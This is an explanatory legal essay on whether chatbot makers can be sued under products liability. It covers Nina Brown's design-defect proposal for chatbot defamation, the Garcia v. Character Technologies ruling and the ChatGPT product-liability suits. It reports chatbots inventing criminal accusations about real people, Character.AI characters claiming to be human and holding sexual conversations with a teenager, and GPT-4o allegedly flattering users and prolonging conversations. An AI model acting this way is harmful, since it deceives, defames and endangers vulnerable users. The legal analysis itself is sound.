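# Nina Brown's products-liability framing and the product suits against chatbot makers

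## Nina Brown's 2023 proposal to treat chatbot defamation as a product defect

Chatbots such as ChatGPT can harm people with the text they produce. Some have falsely accused real people of crimes, and lawsuits that families and users began filing in 2024 allege that others have contributed to deaths and psychological harm. Two bodies of American law might apply. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, and much of it depends on the speaker's state of mind. Products liability holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products, and it depends mainly on the product's condition. In 2023, Nina I. Brown argued that products liability could handle chatbot defamation better than defamation law's own tests of fault. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a death to proceed against a chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

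Brown is a communications professor at Syracuse University who studies media law. Her article, *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), appeared in a symposium on artificial intelligence and speech in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. It begins with harms that predate ChatGPT. Amazon's Alexa had suggested harmful acts to users, and Google's autocomplete had drawn defamation suits by suggesting words such as "fraud". Brown writes that no human was directly responsible for the words in these cases, since the human had "taught the chatbot how to pull the levers on its own". She asks who, if anyone, is responsible for the result.

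### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

A defamation claim concerns a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. Travis Wheeler's *Negligent Injury to Reputation* (2006) gives the usual list of elements from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. They are a false and defamatory statement about another person, an unprivileged publication to a third party, fault amounting at least to negligence, and in some cases proof of special harm. "Publication" here means any communication to someone other than the person defamed, as Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), so a chatbot's answer to a single user is enough.

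The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts look at what the defendant actually believed when the statement was published. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence, the failure to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled out liability without fault for statements on matters of public concern. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, notes on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that such liability may still be possible for statements on purely private matters, though almost every state requires negligence there too.

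Brown objects that these rules depend on someone's state of mind, when no relevant mind is present as a chatbot generates a defamatory sentence. Clay Calvert quotes her in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* (2025) as saying that "even the most sophisticated chatbots lack mental states." The developers have typically never seen the sentence, because their system composes answers on demand and the user reads the answer before any employee could. Volokh agrees that a company is highly unlikely to know, at the design stage, that its program will spread a particular falsehood about a particular person.

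The argument is strongest for public figures, who must prove what somebody knew. It is weaker for private plaintiffs, because a company can be careless even if no one there thought about the sentence in question, just as a carmaker can be careless about brakes without foreseeing a particular crash. But private plaintiffs lack an agreed standard of carelessness. Libel cases supply one for reporters and editors, such as whether they checked the story, but a language model has no reporters or editors.

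### Defects instead of states of mind

In a negligence suit, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that it took reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Under strict liability, it is liable for a defective product even if it took those steps, as The Dispatch explains in its account of the *Garcia* ruling. The classic defence of strict liability comes from the California judge Roger Traynor. He reasoned, in Open Casebook's summary, that manufacturers can pass losses on to their customers, while seriously injured people cannot spread the cost and consumers cannot protect themselves.

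*Built to Blame*, a law firm's guide, lists the three kinds of defect that lawyers distinguish. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, like the crack in the one cracked bottle in a batch. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, present in every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Failure to warn means that warnings of a foreseeable risk are missing or inadequate.

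A false accusation from a chatbot will rarely be a manufacturing defect, since the model is usually working as its developers built it. Failure to warn also fits awkwardly, because the warning goes to the user, while the person whose reputation is damaged is usually someone else, whom a disclaimer protects only if readers take it seriously. That leaves design defects, which Brown emphasizes. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell in *Risky Speech Systems* (2024), quotes her as saying that a defect could exist where the design of a model "made it likely to generate defamatory statements".

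Kaminski reports four examples of what Brown has in mind:

- training the model on datasets full of false content
- giving sensational content priority over accuracy
- taking no steps to make hallucinations less likely (a hallucination is a fabricated statement that the model presents as fact)
- failing to test the system

The examples include both flaws in the model and failures by the company. An expert could in principle find the effects of a bad dataset or a bias towards sensational output in the model itself. A failure to test is the company's conduct, and an untested model may still be a good one, so the omission is better evidence of negligence than of a defect. Liability for defective design is called strict, but American law has moved it closer to negligence, which makes the distinction less important. According to the Restatement's commentary, the design standard has the same general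 objectives as negligence liability, and a plaintiff normally has to identify a reasonable alternative that the maker passed over.

Catherine Sharkey of New York University took a similar view. In April 2023 she told The Washington Times (2023) that the law was not ready to attribute malice to a machine and that the future lay in product liability claims.

### An alternative claim, or a way to judge fault

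Brown proposes two different uses for products liability, and most objections to her article apply to only one of them. In her introduction, Brown suggests that it might serve as "an alternative theory of liability". The plaintiff would then sue over a defective product instead of suing for defamation, and defamation law's fault rules would not apply. Or it might serve as "a framework for assessing fault in a defamation action". The plaintiff would then still have to prove every element of defamation, and the judge would use design-defect reasoning to decide whether the developer was careless.

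The alternative claim faces two obstacles, and Kaminski says Brown addresses both directly. Brown concludes that a chatbot is a product and that the economic loss rule is not a serious barrier. Kaminski allows that readers "may find this part more or less convincing", and there are reasons to doubt both conclusions.

American courts have long distinguished a physical product, such as a book's paper and binding, from the ideas it carries. The standard example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for a book that misidentified poisonous mushrooms as edible. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley thought in 2023 that an AI system might be a product, but observed that courts had not applied products liability to pure speech. Defamation is a hard test for Brown because the harm comes entirely from what the words mean. She has to locate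 the defect in the system that generates the words rather than in the words themselves.

Under the economic loss rule, products liability does not cover financial loss unless the product also injures a person or damages property other than the product. If a machine breaks down and a factory loses a week's sales, the owner must normally seek compensation under the contract of sale. A ruined reputation looks much like those lost sales, because the victim loses a job or customers without being physically injured.

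Wheeler studied related cases in which people sought damages for harm to their reputation without pleading defamation. One plaintiff was a dentist who blamed his substandard work on defective supplies. Many courts reject such claims as defamation in disguise. The Iowa Supreme Court did so in *Lawrence v. Grinde* (1995), where a client sued his lawyer for malpractice after the lawyer's omission in a bankruptcy filing led to the client's indictment for fraud. The client wanted damages for harm to his reputation, but the court said he was trying to recover for libel without proving it. Wheeler finds that courts rule this way because ordinary negligence law has no built-in protection for free speech and because many judges distrust claims for reputational damage as hard to prove or foresee.

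A chatbot plaintiff would need a precedent like *Quinones v. United States* (1974), in which a retired federal agent complained that false employment records had cost him a job. The court separated the government's duty to keep accurate records from its duty to communicate them accurately. Only the claim about communication counted as defamation, so the claim about record-keeping could proceed as negligence. Brown's alternative claim similarly separates designing a model well from publishing what it generates. But Wheeler thinks the reasoning in *Quinones* is spurious, since the only point of keeping accurate records is to avoid communicating inaccurate ones, and several courts have declined to follow it. The same objection can be made to a duty to design a chatbot that does not defame. A later appeals decision, *Jorgensen v. Massachusetts Port Authority* (1990), helps Brown even less. Under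 its rule, a claim belongs to defamation law if the defendant harmed someone's reputation by conveying an idea to others. That rule covers a chatbot's false sentence, though it did not cover the claim of pilots whose airliner slid off an icy runway, because leaving ice on a runway communicates nothing.

None of this applies when a plaintiff sues for defamation and uses product law only to show negligence. The plaintiff then does not need to show that the chatbot is a "product", and the economic loss rule does not come up. Micah Musser, Catherine Wang and Jake Karr, of a law clinic at New York University, developed this approach in a *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (2024), which cites Brown's pages on design defects. They filed it in support of neither side in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia libel suit that OpenAI went on to win. They argue that a developer who leaves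 out safeguards that have become normal in the industry may be negligent, just as a publisher may be for ignoring the profession's customs for checking a story.

Musser and colleagues also argue that the plaintiff should have to name a specific design choice, feasible at the time, that would have prevented the falsehood. Many computer scientists believe that developers can reduce hallucination but never remove it. If knowing about that risk were enough for negligence, releasing any language model would be negligent, and the constitutional requirement of fault would have no effect.

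### A bookkeeper and an invented conviction

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Calder, a bookkeeper with no public profile, applies for a job. The hiring manager asks a chatbot about her background, and it answers that she was convicted of embezzling from a former employer. Calder has never stolen anything, and there was no conviction. The manager hires someone else and, when Calder asks, tells her why.

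Calder can meet most of the requirements of ordinary defamation law. The statement is false, it is about her, and the manager read it. The developer may argue, as OpenAI did in *Walters*, that its disclaimers prevent any reasonable reader from treating the output as fact. Musser and colleagues answer that disclaimers are only part of the context, which also includes the company's marketing of the tool as reliable. Harm is unusually easy to show here. John Goldberg, reviewing Volokh's work for Jotwell, thinks a private plaintiff has a strong claim if she can prove she lost a job because of a hallucination, but will struggle with causation and damages if she only hears that the falsehood exists and cannot say who has seen it. Fault is harder to show, because Calder must prove negligence and no employee wrote, edited or read the sentence.

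If she brings Brown's alternative claim, she doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company knew or believed. She does have to prove that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective (say, because the developer trained it on scraped gossip sites and did nothing to correct for them), and that the defect produced the sentence that lost her the job. She would then face the economic loss rule, because her loss is a salary. A judge may also see her complaint as a libel suit with the fault element missing.

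Calder can use design-defect reasoning within a defamation suit to show negligence, the element she was missing, while keeping the elements she could already prove. Her expert testifies that a feasible check on allegations of crime would have caught the invented conviction, and that competitors were using one. A jury could find the omission negligent. This is the better of Brown's two routes for someone in Calder's position, though it may be expensive because she needs an expert and the company holds most of the evidence about how the model was developed.

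If Calder were a state senator, she would have to prove actual malice, and a careless design does not amount to knowledge of falsehood. Musser and colleagues suggest that particularly egregious design conduct might support an inference of actual malice, but that covers few cases. For most public figures, only the alternative claim would remove the actual malice requirement.

### The constitutional objection

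Kaminski describes the products approach as "a sort of hack" to get around actual malice, and she is unsure that the Supreme Court would tolerate it after *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). *Counterman* was a criminal case about threats, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Court still required prosecutors to prove something about the speaker's own state of mind, not just how a reasonable person would take the words. The justices were mainly worried that people unsure of what counts as a threat would hold back lawful speech, and an intent requirement reduces that risk. Liability for false statements about public figures can likewise deter harsh but legitimate criticism. If the Constitution requires proof of a mental state in those cases, a plaintiff should not be able to avoid it by suing over a defective product instead.

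*How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?*, an essay from Middle Tennessee State University, takes this worry further. It argues that AI developers, unlike newspapers, cannot review every sentence before publication, so fear of liability would push them towards blunt tools that might close off whole subjects to users.

The objection is serious for claims by public figures and for any claim that actually imposes strict liability. It is much weaker against a claim by Calder the bookkeeper, who can already recover under *Gertz* by proving negligence. Kaminski herself sees room in the *Counterman* reasoning to move away from specific intent, and she mainly objects that Brown does not address the question.

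### Volokh's blocking duty and Bambauer's question of duty

Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* (2023) works within libel law and treats negligent product design as an analogy for negligence in a defamation case, which is close to Brown's framework for fault. Volokh adds a list of precautions that a jury might consider unreasonable to omit. A program could check that any quotation it outputs exists in its training data. If that proves infeasible, it could stop using quotation marks outside fiction, since readers take them to mean that the words are real.

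A developer could also have the program check its accusations with an automatic follow-up question before the user sees the answer. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for law professors with criminal convictions, one answer described plagiarism allegations against a real professor. He asked for more detail, and the program withdrew the allegations as an error. Volokh also noticed that a 100-page OpenAI document on the risks of GPT-4 discussed hate speech and violence at length but did not mention libel.

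Volokh has a separate argument for actual malice, which he calls "notice-and-blocking". Once a victim alerts the company to a specific falsehood and provides evidence, someone there knows the statement is false. If the company then does not take reasonable steps to stop the program from repeating it, the company is acting with knowledge or reckless disregard. Volokh imagines a filter that compares each output with a list of assertions already reported as false, which would not require changing the model. He doubts that a company whose program does well on the bar exam could claim it cannot detect one person's name alongside an embezzlement conviction. Kaminski presents this duty as resting on Brown's products-liability idea, but Volokh relies more on libel precedent, particularly a case in which a newspaper declined to listen to tapes that might have cleared the man it was accusing.

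Notice-and-blocking would help Senator Calder, who has almost no other recourse, but it would do little for the bookkeeper, because the job is already gone by the time she learns of the sentence.

Volokh also gives arguments against his own analogy. He says that lay juries may misjudge what was technically feasible, start-ups may be unable to get insurance, and developers may respond by making their programs say less about named people, including things that are true. In a post on the aggregate costs of liability, he sets out the argument for limiting negligent-design claims to physical injury and property damage, because a car crash is worse than a slur. He considers the question difficult. Accepting that argument would rule out both of Brown's uses of products liability, but not product claims over physical harm.

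"Negligent AI Speech", an essay in the same symposium by University of Florida law professor Jane Bambauer, deals with physical harm. Bambauer works with negligence, so before any inquiry into design she asks whether the developer owes the injured person a duty of care. Her introduction points out that without one, the claim fails early, however careless the company was. The answer depends on the analogy a court picks. If a chatbot is like a book, the mushroom case governs and the reader usually loses, but if it is like a doctor or lawyer giving advice, the duty is higher. Bambauer also considers comparing developers to parents of "wandering precocious children", who may be liable for poor supervision. That comparison would direct courts to what a developer did about recurring harms. According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, she recommends that courts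 start by presuming that AI output deserves the same treatment as search results or mass media, which for most injured users would mean no recovery.

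## Why the Garcia court let product claims against Character.AI proceed

Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, dismissed one of Megan Garcia's claims and let the rest proceed. A judge who started from Bambauer's presumption would probably have ended most of the lawsuit at the outset. The economic loss rule, which is a problem for Brown's proposal, did not come up because Garcia was suing over her son's death, but the case did raise the question of whether a chatbot is a product.

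### What Garcia alleged and what the judge had to decide

Character Technologies, a start-up, runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with chatbots that play fictional figures, celebrities or roles such as a teacher. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using it in April 2023, aged 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. (The ruling misprints the year as 2025; ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* gives the correct year.) In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both founders had previously worked at Google and had returned there by then.

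Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted within a couple of months, mostly to Characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, and that some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia also said that Characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm", that dots appeared as if someone were typing, and that many Characters insisted they were real people. In Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025), a company spokesperson responded that Character.AI has safety features for minors, including measures against "conversations about self-harm".

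The defendants moved to dismiss. On such a motion, the judge assumes, without weighing evidence, that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether those facts would plausibly make the defendant liable. The judge does not have to accept legal conclusions presented as facts. A plaintiff who survives the motion can demand documents and testimony, and the defendant can try again at summary judgment, when the judge does look at the evidence. Judge Conway therefore decided only that the law could give Garcia a remedy if she proved what she alleged (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 21 May 2025). She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

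### How the app became a product

Strict liability in Florida requires a product, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Garcia replied that it had features of both.

Florida's Supreme Court adopted section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the standard statement of strict products liability, in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976). Section 402A does not define "product", but its commentary gives examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. The later Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and also includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Florida's Supreme Court considers the purpose of the rule and what other states have done before it extends strict liability to a new situation. It has used that method to cover injured bystanders and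 companies that lease out goods.

Good precedents supported Character Technologies. Courts have refused to treat ideas or words as products in many cases, including *Winter*, the mushroom case. They also refused in *Wilson v. Midway Games*, where a mother blamed a video game for an attack on her son; *Watters v. TSR*, a case about *Dungeons & Dragons*; and *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a case about games, films and internet material that had allegedly led someone to kill.

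Conway relied on two Florida cases about apps to let the claims proceed. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. The trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas expressed in it. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), the plaintiff complained that the dating app's maker had chosen to omit age detection and to show the nearest users first. A magistrate judge recommended treating those as design choices, separate from anything users wrote to each other.

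*Brookes* and *Grindr* are weak authority, because *Brookes* is one state trial judge's decision and the parties in *Grindr* ended the case before the district judge had adopted the recommendation. Their facts also differ considerably from Garcia's. The harm in *Brookes* did not come from the meaning of any words, and the messages in *Grindr* came from other people, whereas Sewell's conversations were with the defendant's own system. Conway could also draw on other courts' rulings about social media platforms, but those are split.

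She then sorted Garcia's complaints. Some concerned content, namely the sexual conversations and the Characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design:

- the app did not confirm users' ages
- it had no mechanism for reporting problems
- the Characters used human mannerisms
- users could not exclude indecent content

Conway concluded that Character.AI is a product for Garcia's claims only to the extent that they arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She did not hold that chatbots in general are products, or that a harmful sentence can itself be a defect.

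### The step from design to harm

Garcia herself attributed much of the harm to Sewell to the conversations. Conway addressed this in only one sentence, writing that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

This is too generous as a test for separating design claims from content claims. A chatbot can produce any given sentence only because of how its developers trained it and which safeguards they left out. Likewise, a reader of the mushroom guide in *Winter* could rely on the wrong description only because the publisher had printed it without checking. If a causal link from design to words is enough, anyone harmed by words can plead a design defect, and the limit Conway set in her next sentence excludes almost nothing.

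The facts also make the claim doubtful for some of the features. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages twelve and up, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in. It would have helped only if the company had also kept teenagers out or given them a tamer version. Garcia's son might not have used a reporting tool, since she alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a Character. A filter for indecent content might have worked if his parents had switched it on, but she said that they did not know what the app really was. Garcia did not have to fill these gaps with evidence at this stage, though she might have done so later.

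The human mannerisms bear directly on the alleged harm, which is that a boy became attached to a Character and believed it was real. But a stutter, or a claim to be a real person, is part of what the Character says. Garcia's theory therefore faces an awkward trade-off, because the features that are easiest to separate from the words seem to have the weakest connection to the death.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law at Santa Clara University, rejects the distinction between defects in an app and ideas in an app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he calls it "illusory" because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He also thinks that designing an app is a form of expression, and that products liability covers physical goods and never online services. A month before Conway ruled, a federal judge in Illinois was similarly skeptical in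 *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a suit over allegedly addictive games. The plaintiffs said that the companies could fix the defective features without changing any content. The judge compared this argument to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers and then saying that the books' content was unaffected.

The usual reply is that an age check or a reporting tool restricts no message, because adults can still have the same conversations with the same Characters. Jane Bambauer takes roughly this view in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a Reason post from the day after the ruling. She disagrees with Judge Conway about speech but says the product analysis "seems correct". She writes that Conway confined the product claims to things like age checks and control over indecent content, and so avoided the First Amendment defences that media companies normally raise against design claims.

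Bambauer is more persuasive on age checks and reporting tools. A child-resistant cap can be defective even though one has to know what is in the medicine bottle to see why it needs the cap. The same reasoning applies to an age check, even though one has to know what the app does to see why it needs one. The cliffhanger comparison works for the mannerisms, because an order to make Characters less lifelike would change how they talk.

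Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them online. That was a fair reading of the cases in May 2025. The next month, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The decision concerns sexual material that the state may keep from minors, so it helps with Garcia's complaint about sexual conversations. It is much less relevant to an app whose conversations are mostly about other things.

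### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. They relied on the rights of users, who they said were entitled "to receive speech regardless of its source", a phrase that the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes from a brief. Goldman suspects that relying on users' rights was tactical, because a company that says it is publishing the chatbot's words is easier to sue for defamation.

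Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, because Garcia wanted to restrict the distribution of Character.AI. People usually cannot invoke the rights of others in court, but judges make exceptions for sellers whose customers would lose access to something. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer.

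The company still had to show that what users received was speech, and here Conway was not satisfied. The defendants had compared Characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which involve protected expression. She wanted to know how a chatbot resembled them. Video games have protection because they communicate ideas, through plot and dialogue among other things, and she thought the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" do so. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system that generates a chatbot's text.)

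Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett wrote that an algorithm which removes posts supporting a particular position carries out an expressive choice made by a human. She then asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case, and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output is speech.

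The judge also did not hold that Character.AI's output isn't speech. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called the ruling a "punt" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The defendants could have raised the issue again at summary judgment, and Goldman read "at this stage" as an invitation to do so.

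Critics have attacked even the court's hesitation over whether chatbot output is speech. Goldman writes that stringing words together is "literally the definition" of speech and that the only open question is who is speaking. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers express themselves by choosing training data and adjusting the model until it produces what they want, and that users express themselves through their prompts. The brief also notes that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. Bambauer noticed that Conway, a few pages after doubting whether the output was expressive, referred to "expressions within the app".

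On defamation, Brown's subject, FIRE's lawyers add that a chatbot's output cannot defame anyone if it is not speech, yet courts were already hearing defamation suits over such output.

There are serious arguments on the other side. Peter Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, and his survey of scholars who disagree with him shows that they also disagree about whose speech it is. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute it to the programmers, while Cass Sunstein attributes it mainly to the users. Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center represented Garcia, told Bloomberg Government that chatbot output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts. His argument fits an app whose developer does not know what a Character will say next, but it does not address the users' right to receive information, which is the right the defendants invoked.

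The critics are probably right that a chatbot's conversation in English doesn't fall outside the First Amendment altogether. Bambauer, following Volokh, asks whether Florida could otherwise ban ChatGPT from criticizing its governor. But protection would not have ended the whole case. Daniel Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that courts can still hold companies liable for some harms from protected speech, depending on what the law aims at and how much speech it suppresses. A ruling for the defendants would have most threatened Garcia's complaints about what the Characters said. FIRE's lawyers cite decades of decisions in which courts refused to hold broadcasters, publishers and game makers liable for the effects of ideas on their audience, including one from Florida about a boy allegedly addicted to violent television. Garcia's complaints about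 age checks would have had a much better chance of surviving.

### Negligence, Google and the founders

Garcia's negligence claim required a duty of care, and Bambauer, in an earlier essay, expects many such suits to fail on that point. Florida law normally imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless the defendant has taken that person into custody or control, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell, and Conway found no authority for her argument that control over the app was enough. But under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce it or take precautions. Under a later decision, they must also be able to control the risk. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew the dangers, and Conway held that by releasing the app they created a foreseeable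 risk they could control.

Conway limited the product claims to defects in the app, but she did not limit the duty of care in this way. A negligence claim might therefore cover the content of the conversations, subject to the First Amendment defence she had left open.

The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. The defendants objected that she had not alleged any habit of reading warnings or monitoring his use of technology, but Conway knew of no rule that required her to. Conway also allowed claims under Florida's consumer protection law, for unjust enrichment, and for breach of a statute against simulating sexual activity live online before a child. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not let Garcia amend it. That claim requires outrageous conduct, which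 in Florida typically means offensive physical contact. The conduct was also directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present.

Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia answered that Google had supplied a component. According to her complaint, Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds. They left to found Character Technologies. In 2023 Google provided the start-up with cloud computing, and in 2024 it licensed the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the two men.

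Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration created the defect that caused the harm. Conway said it would not be enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Conway found it sufficient that Garcia alleged Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that without Google's specialized chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product".

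Goldman fears that any company that lets others build on its language model could now be strictly liable for whatever they build. Conway relied on closer involvement than that, emphasizing how much Google allegedly did for this one customer. Goldman's worry is still reasonable, because a plaintiff who can show that the model itself was defective does not need to prove that the defendant helped integrate it. The Google ruling is also in tension with the limit on product claims, because the defect Conway identified was "the anthropomorphic nature of the LLM", and a language model seems human mainly through the text it produces.

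The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models. Goldman replies that Google or Character Technologies may have dealt with those concerns afterwards, a possibility the judge could not consider on a motion to dismiss.

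The founders separately argued that a Florida court had no personal jurisdiction over them. Garcia argued that the company was their alter ego, alleging that they had set it up to get around Google's safety rules and then left it "a shell". Conway refused to dismiss them from the case for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on jurisdiction. The timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows that one founder renewed his request for dismissal in August 2025 and Garcia opposed it that December, with no ruling before the case ended.

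### The attempted appeal and the settlement

A defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, the judge may permit an immediate appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer might significantly speed up the case. Character Technologies and Google asked for that permission, and FIRE's lawyers wrote in support. They argued that the status of chatbot output was a pure question of law whose answer might dispose of the entire suit, and that early rulings on new technology tend to shape the law for decades.

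Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reports that Conway rejected as unhelpful four requests to file outside briefs on whether to allow an immediate appeal. In July she denied permission for the appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the suit would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the question was not purely legal because the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations.

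On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled, and the court dismissed the case. Clare Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that the agreement covered Google and both founders and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The parties had 90 days to finalize the settlement or ask to reopen the case. The court extended that deadline in April, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026), a June decision about a law firm's claim to fees. Lawyers can still cite Conway's ruling, published as 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157, but no other judge has to follow it, and no appeals court had reviewed it before the settlement.

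## Whether ChatGPT is a product and what would make it defective

Many of the current suits over whether a chatbot is a product concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate a group of them as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Coordination brings suits from different California counties before one judge, who can rule on common issues and organize the evidence, though each suit may still get its own trial. The lawyers who asked for coordination listed eight cases, but four more plaintiffs gave notice before the hearing, so the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) names twelve. Mealey's counted ten in March.

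Five of the original eight suits are over deaths, two of them of teenagers. In the other three, users say ChatGPT left them with delusions. All eight concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The plaintiffs object that it remembers intimate details, has human mannerisms, tends to agree with and flatter users (sycophancy), and prolongs conversations. Two of the firms behind the petition had also brought Garcia's suit, and they told the court that the first case against OpenAI built largely on the Character.AI litigation. More suits followed, including Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, which again pairs strict liability with negligence.

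None of the reported rulings up to early December 2026 appears to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Murphy's order paused the coordinated cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself is suing in federal court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause that suit in favour of a state case over the mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only whether the two cases could run side by side.

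The question is also before a federal court in Florida, where plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for encouraging the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of their suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### Product or service

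OpenAI's filings in the California cases call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Strict liability covers products but not services because service providers usually deal with customers directly and adapt the work to them. A customer injured by a service therefore knows whom to sue and can often show what went wrong, while someone injured by a mass-produced machine has never met the manufacturer and cannot see how it made its decisions.

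In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles treated social media platforms as services rather than products in coordinated suits over young people's alleged addiction to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for the opposite result, sets out her reasons. Platforms are intangible, and she thought people use them too differently for the usual design-defect tests to work. She compared applying product law to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She considered negligence law more adaptable and let the negligence claims continue.

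In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in *K.G.M. v. Meta* without hearing the product claims. But in November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

Other judges have been more open to product claims. The federal court handling the parallel social media suits asked whether each challenged feature was enough like a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. In *Neville v. Snap*, families sued over the deaths of minors who had bought fentanyl from other Snapchat users. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and declined to settle it on a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. Courts applying California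 law have even disagreed about Uber's app. SCOCAblog reports that two California courts treated it as part of a transport service, while a federal court held that it was a product.

The essay's main argument for treating platform features as products is that they are mass-produced. A company designs them once and distributes them to millions of people with whom it has no personal dealings. Each person sees different content, but a hammer is still a product even though people build different things with it. The argument applies at least as well to ChatGPT, because everyone using a given version gets the same underlying model and no employee tailors the answers to the customer.

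The hammer comparison is incomplete because ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user and may draw on what it has stored about that person. Kuhl's worry about varied use is therefore stronger here than it was for Instagram. How much it matters depends on what the plaintiff says is defective. If OpenAI instructs its model never to end a conversation about suicide, that instruction is the same for everyone, and a jury can assess it without surveying how people use the app. Sycophancy is harder to assess because it varies with the conversation and consists largely of what the chatbot says.

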